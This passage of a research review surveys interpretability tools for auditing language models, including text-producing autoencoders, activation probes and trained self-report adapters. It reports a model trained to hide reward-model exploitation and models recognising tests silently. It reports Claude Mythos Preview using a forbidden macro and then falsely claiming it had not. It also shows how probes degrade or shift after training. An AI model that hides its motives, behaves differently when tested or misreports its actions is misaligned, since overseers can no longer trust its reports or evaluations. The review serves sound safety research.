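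The choice of layer also affects what an internal test finds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known faults in reward models while hiding that it did so. An autoencoder just before the midpoint of the network produced texts that mentioned reward models. One at two-thirds of the depth produced texts about the model's specific habits but not the motive behind them. Auditing agents with a text-producing autoencoder could find the motive without seeing the training data, though most attempts failed. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The website Noqta reports success rates of 12% to 15% with the text-producing autoencoder and under 3% without it.

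### Whether a model recognises a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an autoencoder to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without mentioning it. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the autoencoder's description of any of them referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of responses, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

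No one can directly observe what the model took its situation to be, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measured rate, and steering it away lowered the rate. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations. The measure is useful for comparisons but not as an absolute rate. On a blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, because the measure samples only 50 tokens of a long response.

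If blackmail falls after a training step while this measure rises, the model may simply have become better at spotting tests.

### Models that report their own changes

Another approach is to train a model to describe how fine-tuning changed it. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and the later *Introspection Adapters* (2026) did this for behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. In *Introspection Adapters*, one LoRA adapter is trained on many models at once, each with a known behaviour, and is then applied to a model that wasn't used to train it.

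A developer is more likely to worry about unintended side effects. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues downloaded 213 fine-tuned adapters for Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, most of them made by other people for their own purposes. They measured how readily each fine-tuned model complied with 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories, compared with the original model. They then trained another adapter that receives the original layer's output and the change made by fine-tuning as separate inputs. It had to report whether the model had become safer, become riskier or stayed the same in a given category.

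| Tested on | Model | Asked without training | Always the commonest label | Probe | Trained self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fine-tunes, familiar categories | Qwen3 14B | 12.9% | 64.6% | 66.4% | 72.6% |
| New fine-tunes, familiar categories | Gemma 3 12B | 29.4% | 53.7% | 50.9% | 60.6% |
| New fine-tunes, new categories | Qwen3 14B | 22.3% | 48.4% | 45.0% | 56.3% |
| New fine-tunes, new categories | Gemma 3 12B | 31.8% | 51.0% | 47.1% | 51.9% |

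Without training, asking a model how it has changed works no better than guessing, which would give 33%. Training helps, but in the last row the self-report is barely better than always giving the most common label. On a score that weights rare and common labels equally, it did worse there than random guessing (26.3 against 31.3). When the fine-tunes were familiar and only the categories were new, the probe did better on average than the self-report. The adapter's main advantage is that it can also describe the change, and its descriptions were much better than those of untrained models.

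Activation patching showed that the model's choice between "safer" and "riskier" depended mostly on feed-forward blocks in the later layers. This is evidence about how the model produces its report, but it doesn't show which layers fine-tuning had made safer or riskier.

### Whether probes stay valid after an update

A developer who uses the same probe before and after a training step assumes that the probe still measures the same thing. Duan (2026) tested this assumption in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, using Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B with probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private data and requests to refuse. Duan kept each probe fixed while the model changed and counted how often the probe's ranking score, the AUC, fell by at least 0.05.

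Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, caused such a drop in probe performance in only 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning with LoRA or its variants did so in 43% to 54%. Across all updates, probes for private data dropped this much most often (57% of cases) and probes for refusal least often (8%). Fine-tuning weakened probes at most depths, and when Duan combined it with quantisation, the damage was greatest in the middle layers.

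Newly trained probes recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still present but represented differently. Duan also realigned the new activations with the old ones without using labels, which repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Another method describes each activation by its similarities to a fixed set of reference examples. These similarities stay the same if all the activations rotate together. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes that used these similarities lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average in Qwen2.5 7B after updates that included refusal training.

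Standard probes clearly deteriorated after refusal training in that study, although Duan had found refusal probes fairly stable on the same test set, XSTest. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can remain usable even after a model is trained on another model's reasoning. A developer therefore has to test a probe on the updated model to know whether it still works. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, fits probes on the unmodified model, keeps those that generalise across datasets, and measures their drift in every fine-tuned version.

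A probe can keep a perfect AUC after training and still fail to detect harmful texts at its original threshold. Suppose a probe raises an alarm for scores above 0, and harmful texts score 3 while harmless ones score −1. If training lowers every score by 4, they become −1 and −5. Harmful texts still rank above harmless ones, so the AUC is still 1, but no text triggers the alarm. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found this kind of shift after training against a fixed probe. Harmful and harmless texts stayed separable, but both moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary.

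### How system cards combine the evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic used both behavioural and internal evidence to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them in 2026. An audit typically began with odd behaviour. In one case, a rigged calculation tool gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that. A separate method that traces how individual features influence an answer supported this explanation.

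An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. They later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. In the Mythos Preview audit, the model used a macro after being told not to and added a line saying it hadn't. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

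Anthropic also repeated nine alignment evaluations while steering Opus 4.6 away from the representation of being tested, and plans to include autoencoder checks for test awareness in future audits. In all these cases, Anthropic started with a question about the model's behaviour, found a possible explanation in its activations, and checked that explanation with another method. But the audits examined finished models and had no matched training runs for comparison, so they can't show what a single training step did. Anthropic also conducted all of them on its own models.

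### A protocol for testing a claim about middle layers

Combining the methods above with controlled training would be a good way to test, for example, whether training on documents about honest AIs makes a model more honest by changing its middle layers.

1. Train several copies of one model from the same checkpoint. Give half of them the documents about honest AIs, and give the others as many tokens of similar documents on an unrelated subject. Mix ordinary web text into both, so that a constant shift towards the subject doesn't look like a change in values. Use several random seeds for each.
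2. Test honesty in situations unlike any in the training data, with several wordings of each, and check whether the model recognises the tests. People who had no part in the training should write these tests and keep them private.
3. At several depths, fit new probes for honesty in every copy. Use descriptions of activations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.
4. Divide the network into five blocks of layers. Replace one block at a time in an honest-document copy with the same block from a control copy, and repeat the behavioural tests. Then do the reverse. Swap blocks between two control copies as well, to measure the damage that a swap does by itself.
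5. Train every copy further, first on unrelated conversations and then on data in which 2% of the examples reward lying. Repeat steps 2 to 4 after each round.

Suppose the control copies are honest in 40% of cases and the others in 70%. The claim would have strong support if replacing the three middle blocks together lowered honesty from 70% to about 45%, replacing either end block had little effect, and transferring only the middle blocks into a control copy raised its honesty to about 65%. If replacing the last block had the largest effect, the claim would be wrong. If every block had about the same effect, the honesty would depend on the whole network.

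Activation patching could also show the depth at which the difference starts to affect the answer. It can't replace the block swaps, because an activation at layer 20 includes whatever the first few layers added.

The further training could change the conclusion. The model might stay honest while the effect moves to the last block, which would mean the middle layers mattered for learning honesty but not for keeping it. Or the honesty might fade after a few thousand unrelated examples, as the documents' advantage did in the animal-welfare experiment. It would then hardly matter which layers had been responsible for the honesty.
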